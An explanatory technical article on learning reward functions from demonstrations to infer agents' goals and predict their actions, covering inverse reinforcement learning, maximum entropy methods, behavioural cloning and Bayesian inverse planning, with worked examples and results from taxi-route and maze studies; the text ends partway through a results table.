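# Inferring goals and predicting actions from demonstrations using learned reward models

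## What can be inferred from watching an agent act?

An observer can watch an agent, such as a person, an animal or a machine, and try to work out what it values, what outcome it is trying to reach, or what it will do next. Researchers in robotics and machine learning build systems that make these inferences automatically, for example so that a robot can help someone without waiting for instructions. Many of these systems first learn a reward function, which scores how good each situation is for the agent, and derive their predictions from it. Others learn to predict goals or actions directly.

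*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home and walks east. Her grocery shop is to the northeast and her workplace is to the southeast. She can get to the shop equally fast by going east then north or north then east, but she consistently prefers to go north first because that route passes through a park. Someone watching her first few steps might ask what she values, where she is going and which way she will turn.

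Suppose a woman walks east and stays equally far from her workplace and the grocery store at each step. An observer who assumes only that she takes the shortest route cannot tell from these steps which place she is going to. An observer who has seen her earlier walks knows that she rarely sets out east when she wants groceries, and can infer that she is probably going to work. The two observers reach different conclusions from the same steps because they make different assumptions about how her goals affect her movements.

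### A model of acting over time

Most work on the problem describes such situations as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard textbook account. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here the walker's position. An action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state, such as taking a step north, south, east or west. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On a clear pavement a step east always leads one place east, while on ice it might not. The reward $r(s, a)$ is the number the agent receives for that action in that state. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*,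 write the whole model as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, d_0, \gamma),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the walker goes to work only on weekdays, an observer who wants to predict her actions should include the day of the week in the state.

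A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, $S_0, A_0, R_0, S_1, A_1, R_1$ and so on. The observer sees the states and sometimes the actions, but never the rewards. This observed record is called a behaviour trajectory. Schwarzer and colleagues use "demonstration" only for trajectories in which the person does the task roughly as well as possible, but here it means any trajectory in which the agent is trying to do the task, including clumsy attempts.

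The return adds up the rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

An optimal policy maximizes the expected return from the start, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G_0; \pi]$. Suppose the town is a grid, with the shop three blocks east and three blocks north of home. The step that reaches the shop earns a reward of 10 and ends the walk, every other step earns nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The shortest walk takes six steps, so its return is $0.9^5 \times 10$, about 5.9. A first step west adds two steps to the trip and lowers the return to about 4.8. North and east are equally good first steps. If reaching the park, three blocks north of home, also earns a reward of 1, the walk through the park has a return of about 6.7. The best walk that begins eastward still has a return of about 5.9, so north becomes the only optimal first step.

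### Reward, goal and action

Sutton and Barto hypothesise that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. If so, the reward function already specifies the goal, and an observer can treat the goal as a parameter of that function. In the grid, the reward is $r_g(s) = 10$ when $s = g$ and zero elsewhere, so changing $g$ from the shop to the workplace changes the task. Schwarzer and colleagues use "goal" broadly to mean any compact description of the task that determines the reward function or an optimal policy. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, the goal is the three coordinates of a target position.

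Inferring a goal is therefore a smaller task than inferring a reward function, provided the observer already knows the rest of the reward. Saying "she is going to the shop" leaves out the park. In a similar example from the textbook, a robot earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and incurs a small penalty for jerky motion. The target position alone would leave out the penalty. Goal recognition, as Elhadad and colleagues define it, is narrower still, because the observer only has to choose, from a finite list of candidate goals, the one that best explains the part of the trajectory seen so far.

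To predict what the agent will do from a reward function, the observer has to find the policy that maximises $J(\pi)$, by planning if the transition probabilities are known and by reinforcement learning if they are not. This takes a few lines of arithmetic in the grid, but can take millions of steps of simulated practice for a robot arm with continuous joint movements.

A policy gives an agent's actions directly, but not the reasons for them. "From home, go north" fits both a woman who likes the park and one who hates the traffic on the eastern road. If the city closes the park, the two may well behave differently, and the old policy gives no basis for guessing how. An observer with the right reward function can change the transition probabilities to account for the closure and solve the problem again. For this reason, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from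 humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Osa and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, are more cautious and would ask in each case whether the reward or the policy is the simpler description of the behaviour. They favour the reward for a four-legged robot choosing its footholds, because it lets the robot carry its strategy over to different terrain. For a habit such as always keeping to the left of the pavement, the policy is probably the shorter description.

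### The next action and the intended action

"Predicting the action" can mean predicting either the agent's next action or its intended action. The next action is what the agent will in fact do, mistakes included, while the intended action is the one that would best serve its goal. Suppose the walker is on her way to the shop, looking at her phone, and about to miss her turning. Her next action is to walk straight on, but her intended action is to turn north. A behaviour model expresses this difference formally as a function $b$ from reward functions to policies. If the agent's reward function is $r$, its next action comes from the policy $b(r)$, and its intended action comes from an optimal policy for $r$. The two policies can be the same if the agent always acts optimally.

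Small children seem to grasp what an adult is trying to do even when the attempt fails. I-LABS's *Understanding Intentions and Goals*, a teaching module from the University of Washington, describes an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, with the adult's fingers slipping off the end each time. Infants who had seen only failed attempts carried out the intended acts as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. If they had simply copied what they saw, they would have let their own fingers slip.

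The likely next action and the intended action differ even more when a person gestures, because the person may not be attempting the task at all. In one test condition, Schwarzer and colleagues have the robot arm reach towards the place where an object should go without ever picking the object up. A good forecast is that the arm will keep reaching, although the intended action is to grasp the object and carry it there.

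Whether an observer needs to predict an agent's next action or infer its intended one depends on the use. A driver approaching the distracted walker needs to predict what she will do next, including a careless step off the kerb, while a machine meant to help her needs to infer what she intends to do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes the helper's position as a game between a human and a robot. Both earn reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. The robot gains little from reproducing the human's slips.

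It can be hard to tell a mistake from a preference, though. Suppose the park route took two minutes longer. The walker might think the park worth two minutes, or she might be choosing badly out of habit, and her walks would look the same either way. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann: many pairs of reward function and behaviour model fit the same behaviour, and favouring simple explanations is not enough to identify the true pair. Every method of inference needs either an assumption or data beyond the behaviour itself.

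### Three ways to train

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and produces a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behaviour was optimal and began by describing every reward function that would make it so. When there are finitely many states and the agent's policy is to take action $a_1$ in all of them, the condition is that for every other action $a$

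$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the return the agent can expect from each state if it keeps taking $a_1$. The inequality therefore requires that $a_1$ lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that follow any other action. Far too many reward functions satisfy it. A reward of zero everywhere does so for any policy, according to The Gradient, and adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't affect whether the inequality holds. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by favoring small rewards, zero in most states, that make the best action clearly better than the second best. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a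 later way to settle on a single reward function, maximum entropy IRL, in which a path's probability rises exponentially with its total reward.

When the observer has only sample trajectories, IRL usually treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed. The algorithm guesses the weights, finds a policy that is optimal for them, compares that policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the weights and repeats. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that a procedure of this type finds, in a small number of rounds, a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward. The procedure may never recover that reward, so a system can do a task nearly as well as the person it watched and still be wrong about what she values.

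Behavioural cloning skips the reward and treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with correct answers. The examples are recorded states $s_i$ and the answers are the actions $a_i$ that the agent took in them. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, lay out the procedure, the designer picks a model $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, for instance the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions, and then solves

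$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big).$$

According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), behavioral cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, so that the recorded action is the correct one. This assumption matters if the clone will perform the task, but much less if it will only predict the agent's next action, because it should then reproduce the agent's mistakes. The known weakness of cloning is covariate shift. When a clone acts on its own, small errors carry it into states that the demonstrations never covered, where its errors grow. An observer who predicts one step at a time from the agent's actual position mostly avoids this problem, but one who runs the clone forward to predict the whole route does not. Cloning also needs a record of the actions, and Osa and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to apply it to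 a sequence of images with no data on the expert's movements.

Supervised inference from labelled behaviour, the approach of Schwarzer and colleagues, uses extra data in place of the behaviour model that IRL relies on. The designer collects behaviour on many tasks where the reward function, goal or intended actions are already known, and trains a network to predict one of these from the behaviour. The three versions are called supervised reward, goal and action inference (SRI, SGI and SAI). On a new task, the network receives only the behaviour. SAI resembles cloning in that both produce a policy, but cloning trains on the demonstrated actions, whereas SAI takes its target actions from a separate source, such as a policy that does the task well. SAI can therefore infer the right action even from a trajectory full of errors or from a gesture. The method requires labels for the training tasks,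 and people must behave the same way on new tasks as they did on those.

The approaches also differ in what they need besides recorded behaviour. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that cloning requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities or the reward, while IRL assumes that the learner can interact with the environment to do reinforcement learning once it has a reward.

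| Method | Data and assumptions | What it returns | Further work before it yields an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, a behaviour model, and transition probabilities or a simulator | A reward function | Planning or reinforcement learning |
| Behavioural cloning | State and action pairs from demonstrations | A policy that imitates the recorded actions | None |
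| Supervised inference | Behaviour on many tasks, each with known rewards, a known goal or known intended actions | A reward function, a goal or a policy of intended actions | Planning or reinforcement learning for a reward; a policy for reaching the goal; none for intended actions |

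## How does a learned reward function predict the next action and the goal?

To estimate the probability that a driver will turn left at the next junction, an observer needs a behaviour model as well as a reward function. Perfect optimality is a poor model because it gives every route except the best a probability of zero, so a single odd turn would rule out the driver's true destination. Maximum entropy IRL instead assigns lower probability to paths with lower reward. An observer can use this rule to learn the reward function from past trips, predict the next turn and infer the destination.

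### From matching rewards to matching features

Many reward functions satisfy the optimality condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, partly because of how the condition compares actions. The agent collects the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so actions can differ only in the expected value of the states that follow, as Oh derives in the robotics lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

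Some differences between candidate reward functions, such as doubling every reward, never change which policy is optimal. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other differences do, perhaps only in states where nobody has watched the agent. An observer whose reward function explains every recorded trip could still mispredict the agent's first trip through a new part of town.

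Abbeel and Ng matched features instead of rewards. Let $\phi(s)$ list the features of a state and $w$ their unknown weights, so that the reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted feature totals it produces on average,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(S_t);\, \pi\Big],$$

and the expected return is then simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations differ by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most $\epsilon$. This is why their procedure can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward.

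Matching a demonstrator's feature totals is much less useful for predicting actions than for achieving the same return. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and drives in circles on that trip to make up the difference. The predicted routes would earn the same return as the real ones under any reward based on those two features, but they would be absurd as forecasts.

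### The maximum entropy choice

A companion paper, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chooses among the matching distributions by a general principle: take the one that adds no preference beyond what the feature totals require. Entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the paths $\tau$. Let $f_\tau$ be the feature counts of a path (miles of interstate, number of left turns and so on) and $\tilde f$ the average counts in the demonstrations. The task is to maximise entropy subject to

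$$\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau = \tilde f, \qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here $\theta$ to the first and $\lambda$ to the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 - \theta \cdot f_\tau - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{-\theta \cdot f_{\tau'}}.$$

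Each multiplier in $\theta$ can be read as the reward lost per unit of one feature. The reward of the whole path $\tau$ is then $-\theta \cdot f_\tau$, and $P(\tau)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\theta \cdot f_\tau)$.

Two paths with equal total reward are equally likely, and each unit less of total reward makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The scale of the rewards now matters, which it didn't when the driver was assumed to be perfectly optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which route is best, but it implies that the driver chooses that route more consistently. Setting every reward to zero makes all paths equally likely, so the zero reward no longer explains a driver who clearly prefers some roads to others.

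Gleave and Toyer also mention a game-theoretic justification for maximum entropy. If an opponent may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum entropy distribution minimizes the forecaster's worst-case expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

Applying the exponential to whole paths gives different predictions from applying it to one action at a time, as some earlier methods did. Those methods made each action's probability proportional to $\exp Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose three equally good routes join two towns, and two of them share their first road. The path rule gives each route a probability of one third. The action rule splits the probability equally between the two first roads, so the lone route gets one half and the other two get a quarter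 each. The action rule may also split the probability differently on the way back, although the roads are the same. Ziebart and colleagues identify this as label bias, a known fault of sequence models that normalise one step at a time, and note that it can make the best policy less probable than a worse one.

### Learning the costs without listing the paths

The observer has demonstrations but not $\theta$. Maximising entropy under the feature constraint is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable, so training can climb the log-likelihood. For reward weights $w = -\theta$, the gradient for an average demonstration is

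$$\nabla_w \log P = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau,$$

the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If the driver covers 136.3 interstate miles and the current weights predict 150, the gradient for that feature is −13.7, and the next update makes interstate miles more expensive. Training stops when the two sides agree. When each action has a certain result, the objective has no false peaks in which the search could get stuck.

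Trips to different destinations can share one set of reward weights. Ziebart and colleagues treat each destination as a state where the trip ends and no further reward accumulates, and they assume that a mile of interstate has the same reward wherever the driver is going. Training therefore needs trips with known destinations, but the learned weights apply to destinations that never appeared in the data.

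The sum over paths is hard to compute directly because there are so many paths. A town of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion shortest walks between opposite corners of the town, but only 441 intersections. Dynamic programming therefore stores one running total per intersection instead of one entry per path.

The backward pass starts at the goal, with $Z_g = 1$ there and zero elsewhere. It then repeatedly computes, for each action $a$ leading from $s$ to $s'$,

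$$Z_a = e^{-\text{cost}(a)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_a,$$

holding the goal's value at 1. After enough rounds $Z_s$ equals the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over every path from $s$ to the goal. The forward pass does the same from the starting point $s_0$, producing for each state a total $Z'_s$ over all paths that lead there. Every path through a given action consists of a way in, the action itself and a way out, so the expected number of times the agent takes it is

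$$D_a = \frac{Z'_s \, e^{-\text{cost}(a)} \, Z_{s'}}{Z_{s_0}}.$$

To get the expected feature counts in the gradient, multiply each $D_a$ by that action's features and add the results. If the penalties for using roads are too small, the number of looping paths grows faster than their weights shrink as paths get longer, and the totals do not converge. Ziebart and colleagues run a fixed number of rounds, which limits the length of the paths.

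### When actions have uncertain results

An action's outcome can be random, as when a driver takes a mountain pass and finds it closed. To account for this, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's weight by the probabilities of the transitions along it. This is an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and it is biased when the effect is large.

Suppose a driver can take a safe road with reward −2 or a pass that is equally likely to be open, with reward 0, or closed, with reward −100. The safe road has weight $e^{-2}$, about 0.135. Crossing the open pass has weight $0.5 \times e^0 = 0.5$, and finding it closed has almost none. The rule therefore predicts that the driver will try the pass with probability 0.79, although the pass has an expected reward of −50. This error arises because the rule treats whether the pass is open as something the driver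 can choose. Gleave and Toyer explain that a high enough return can make up for a path's low probability.

Maximum *causal* entropy IRL avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. In effect the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The solution comes from working backwards. At the last step, the agent picks action probabilities to maximise

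$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The best choice makes $\pi(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$, and the value it attains is $\log \sum_a e^{r(s,a)}$. One step earlier the problem has the same form, except that each action's reward now includes the expected value of the next state. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a],$$
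$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$
$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

With a fixed horizon, $Q$, $V$ and $\pi$ also depend on the time step. The ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent takes a maximum over actions, while this equation takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The two nearly agree when one action is far better than the others. For example, actions worth 5 and 1 give 5.02. Two actions worth 5 each give 5.69, and the agent takes each half the time. In the mountain pass example, the average is now inside the exponential. $Q$ is −50 for the pass and −2 for the safe road, so the predicted chance of trying the pass is negligible.

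If each action has only one possible result and there is no discounting, $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the backward total $Z_s$, and the two methods make identical predictions. The gradient is again the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected feature counts, with both discounted if the return is. The likelihood view also lets a designer replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification then no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

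Even complete knowledge of such a policy is not enough to identify the reward. For example, if the reward function adds a bonus when the driver enters a district and subtracts the same amount when the driver leaves, the total reward for every route between two fixed points outside the district stays the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions that lead to a given policy in this kind of model. They show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, narrow the set. Training data from varied conditions is therefore preferable if the observer wants to predict behaviour under new ones.

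### Reading off the next turn and the destination

Once training has fixed the costs, a prediction takes only the sums that the backward pass already computes. When the goal is known, the probability of the next action is the total probability of all the paths that begin with it:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{Z_a}{Z_s}.$$

When the goal is unknown, the observer predicts the next action by averaging the action probabilities for each possible goal, weighted by that goal's current probability. When the destination was known, a reward function learned from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers predicted turns better than models that count past turns.

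The goal posterior comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a driver has gone from $A$ to $B$. The probability of that stretch, given goal $g$, is the total weight of all the paths to $g$ that start with it, divided by the total weight of all paths from $A$ to $g$:

$$P(A \to B \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\text{cost}(A \to B)} \, Z_{B \to g}}{Z_{A \to g}}.$$

The stretch already travelled costs the same whatever the destination. Its factor therefore appears in the score of every goal and disappears when the scores are scaled to add up to one, leaving

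$$P(g \mid A \to B) \propto \frac{Z_{B \to g}}{Z_{A \to g}}\, P(g).$$

The numerator is large when high-reward paths lead from the driver's current position to the goal, and the denominator is large when such paths already existed from the start. A goal therefore gains probability when the driver has made progress towards it, and being nearby is not enough. If one path to each goal has a much higher total reward than the rest, the ratio is roughly the exponential of how much the total reward of the best remaining path has risen since the start.

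For a small example, let a driver leave $A$ for either $X$ or $Y$, with equal prior probability, passing through $B$ or $C$. The trip to $X$ costs 2 via $B$ and 3 via $C$. The trip to $Y$ costs 4 via $B$ and 2 via $C$. Then

$$P(B \mid X) = \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2} + e^{-3}} = 0.731, \qquad P(B \mid Y) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4} + e^{-2}} = 0.119.$$

Before the driver moves, the probability of a turn towards $B$ is the average of 0.731 and 0.119, which is 0.425. If the driver turns that way, the probability of $X$ rises from 0.5 to $0.731 / (0.731 + 0.119)$, or 0.860. The sums over paths give the same result. If the road from $A$ to $B$ costs 1, then $Z_{B \to X}$ is $e^{-1}$ and $Z_{B \to Y}$ is $e^{-3}$. Dividing these by the totals from $A$ gives scores of 1.99 for $X$ and 0.32 for $Y$, and $1.99 / (1.99 + 0.32)$ is about 0.860. If that road costs 1.5 instead and the total cost of each trip stays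 the same, both scores rise by the same factor, so the probability of $X$ doesn't change.

Now let congestion add 2 to the road from $A$ to $C$, and so to both trips via $C$.

| | Normal traffic | Congestion on the road to C |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to X, via B and via C | 2 and 3 | 2 and 5 |
| Cost to Y, via B and via C | 4 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| Chance of turning to B if bound for X | 0.731 | 0.953 |
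| Chance of turning to B if bound for Y | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| Chance of turning to B, goal unknown | 0.425 | 0.726 |
| Probability of X after a turn to B | 0.860 | 0.656 |

The same turn is now weaker evidence about the goal, because half the drivers bound for $Y$ would make it too. A turn towards $C$ is now stronger evidence for $Y$, at 0.913 instead of 0.766. The observer changed the cost of one road without any retraining. Ziebart and colleagues make this their main argument for modelling the reasons for actions, because a road's cost depends only on conditions on that road, while the correct turn depends on conditions all the way to the destination.

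The example assumes that the observer already knows how strongly congestion deters drivers and that the driver knows about the jam. Learning the effect of congestion requires earlier trips made in traffic, and the taxi model included accidents, congestion and closures among its features for this purpose. A driver who doesn't know about the jam will still head for $C$ on many trips to $X$, and the observer will read the turn as strong evidence for $Y$.

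The posterior over destinations depends on where the driver started and where the driver is now, but not on the route between them, because the route's reward cancels out. The posterior is therefore the same for someone who reached $B$ by a long detour as for someone who drove straight there. This follows from assuming that the rewards along a route do not depend on the destination, which would be wrong if, say, people bound for the airport avoided traffic lights more than people going home.

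The prior over destinations can matter as much as the observed movement. In one example from Ziebart and colleagues, a driver going west is clearly not heading to any of three eastern destinations, but the choice between the remaining two depends mainly on how often drivers went to each in the training data. The method also computes the posterior as if the learned costs were exact. Bayesian IRL instead keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, but according to Gleave and Toyer, researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments by 2022. Training also fits the costs to predict whole paths to known destinations, so a system meant only to predict destinations might do better with costs fitted to that task.

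The costs also distinguish the next action from the intended one. In normal traffic, a forecast for a driver bound for $Y$ should include the 0.119 chance of a turn towards $B$. The intended action is the turn towards $C$, the lower-cost route. The 0.119 includes both mistakes and reasons that the features leave out, such as a letter to post near $B$.

### Assuming the costs and inferring only the goal

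Bayesian inverse planning applies the same Bayes' rule but uses fixed costs instead of learning them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) developed it as a theory of how people understand one another. The observer assumes that the agent wants to reach its goal by a short path. In the paper's mazes, a step north, south, east or west costs 1, a diagonal step costs $\sqrt{2}$, and standing still costs 1 until the agent arrives. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the negative expected cost of that action and $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent takes the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, and averaging the action probabilities over these goals predicts the next action. The method can suffer from label bias because it applies the exponential to individual actions rather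 than whole paths.

The approach sets the costs without demonstrations, which makes it attractive when the observer has just met the agent. An earlier version, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), predicted how an agent would act when its surroundings changed.

The 2009 experiments tested whether people reason this way. In the first, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares containing three marked goals. The experimenters told them the dot was an intelligent alien that could not pass through walls. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was, across 99 stimuli. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal one or more times and then judged which of two routes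 it would take from a new starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared four models. One assumes a single fixed goal. Another lets the goal change along the way, and another allows a subgoal, such as an errand before going home. The last is a simple heuristic that looks only at the latest step and guesses the goal it points to. These are the average correlations between each model's predictions and people's ratings, cross-validated so that a more flexible model gains no unfair advantage:

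| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Possible subgoal | Latest step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The heuristic scored 0.96 in the first task without any planning, but this is weak evidence against inverse planning because all the models agree on most trials. The more informative trials are those in which a wall has a gap, the alien walks around the wall anyway, and its latest steps fit the upper and lower right-hand corners equally well. Participants rated the upper corner nearly twice as likely, because an alien bound for the lower one would have gone through the gap. The heuristic rated the two about equally. When the wall was solid, the same early steps counted less against the lower corner. As in the congestion example, what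 the same movements imply about the goal depends on how good the alternatives were.

The assumption about goals mattered most in the third experiment, the only one in which participants predicted actions. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model attributed each detour to a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes. Participants who saw an alien pass through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points expected it to do so again, and only the subgoal model reproduced this prediction.

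No single model best matched participants' ratings in all three tasks, so a critic could object that the best assumption about goals was picked after the fact. Baker and colleagues partly answer this by calculating, without using the ratings, how probable each model makes the aliens' movements. In every experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the ratings. Participants may therefore have worked out from the stimuli what sort of goals the aliens had.

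*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) builds subgoals into IRL itself. It starts from a model by Michini and How that assigns each recorded action to a subgoal. Each subgoal has a reward at one location, and actions are chosen by a softmax rule. That model can find the subgoals in recorded data but predicts poorly, since in a new state it infers the active subgoal from how common each one was overall. Šošić and colleagues make prediction possible by linking subgoals to where and when the agent pursued them. They report that their method predicts better than the earlier model and other IRL methods on all their tasks, even when the true reward did not consist of subgoals.

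High correlations with human ratings show that people infer goals much as the models do, but not that either is right about real agents, because the aliens had no goals beyond the paths the experimenters drew. Distance was also the only reason to prefer one route over another in the mazes. Drivers on real roads have other things to care about. In earlier research that Ziebart and colleagues cite, only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. An observer who assumed that drivers minimise travel time would have to treat the other 65% as noise. The fixed-goal model likewise had to treat detours in the mazes as noise. It fitted people's ratings best with a low $\beta$ of 0.5, and an observer who expects that much noise learns little about the goal from any one step.

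## Do reward models predict people better than models trained directly on their actions?

An observer who only wants to predict actions could learn directly from records of what people did in each situation, without using a reward function. In studies of drivers' routes, models with a learned reward have mostly predicted better than direct models, most clearly when there were few training trips and the destinations were new. In two studies of people playing games, however, models that assumed players would nearly maximise a known reward predicted their actions much worse than behavioural cloning did.

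### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

In the 2008 taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS loggers to record 25 Pittsburgh drivers for three months, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They split the recordings into trips wherever a cab stood nearly still for some time, which is a rough method because a drop-off can look like a long wait at a traffic light. They then learned a single set of costs for all 25 drivers from 80% of the trips and tested it on the rest. A road's cost depended on its type, speed, number of lanes and turns, with an extra term for each segment to capture what those features missed.

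The first task was to predict the next turn when the destination was known, and the test covered 55,725 decisions. The competing methods were Markov models, which here were tables of counts. Each predicted the turn that drivers had made most often at the same junction. One version counted only cases where drivers had just driven the same road segments, and the other only cases where they had the same destination.

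| Method | Correct turns | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Markov model, recent roads | 86.2% | −0.319 |
| Markov model, destination | 85.8% | −0.319 |
| Learned costs, without traffic or time of day | 91.0% | −0.240 |
| Learned costs, with traffic and time of day | 93.2% | −0.201 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means the model gave more probability to what the drivers did. The full cost model made half as many errors as the best Markov model, but some of that lead came from traffic reports and the time of day, which the Markov models did not have. Without that information, the cost model was 91.0% accurate, compared with 86.2% for the best Markov model, which is a fairer comparison.

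Adding the destination did not improve the Markov model's predictions. To match trips by destination, Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into a grid and treated all destinations in one cell as the same. With a single cell covering the whole map, which ignores the destination, the model predicted 85.8% of turns correctly. Accuracy fell to 83.5% with 100 cells, 73.1% with 10,000 and 59.3% with four million. A finer grid locates the destination more precisely, but leaves fewer past trips that went through the same junction to the same cell. With four million cells there is often no such trip, and the model has to guess. Matching on longer histories had the same drawback. If the model guessed whenever it found no match, accuracy fell from 85.8% with one previous segment to 79.3% with 100.

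With unlimited data, extra detail could not have hurt the Markov models. The cost model needs less data because trips to all destinations share one set of costs.

The second task was to predict the whole route between two known points. Ziebart and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it shared at least 90% of its distance with the real route. The learned cost model was correct on 61.0% of trips, compared with 30.1% for the best Markov model. Predicting the fastest route, which involved no learning from the drivers, was correct on 44.0%. A good part of the cost model's lead over the Markov model therefore probably came from planning on a map, and the rest from learning what drivers prefer.

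In the third task, the observer saw the first part of a trip and had to name one location as the destination. The strongest competitor was Predestination, a system that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers make efficient progress towards their goal. These are the average errors in kilometres on 1,881 trips, taking the best version of each competitor at each point:

| Share of trip seen | Learned costs | Predestination | Markov model |
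|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.70 | 7.74 | 9.31 |
| 20% | 5.81 | 7.26 | 8.50 |
| 40% | 5.01 | 5.17 | 7.91 |
| 60% | 4.70 | 4.46 | 7.58 |
| 80% | 3.98 | 3.95 | 6.94 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 3.69 | 6.40 |

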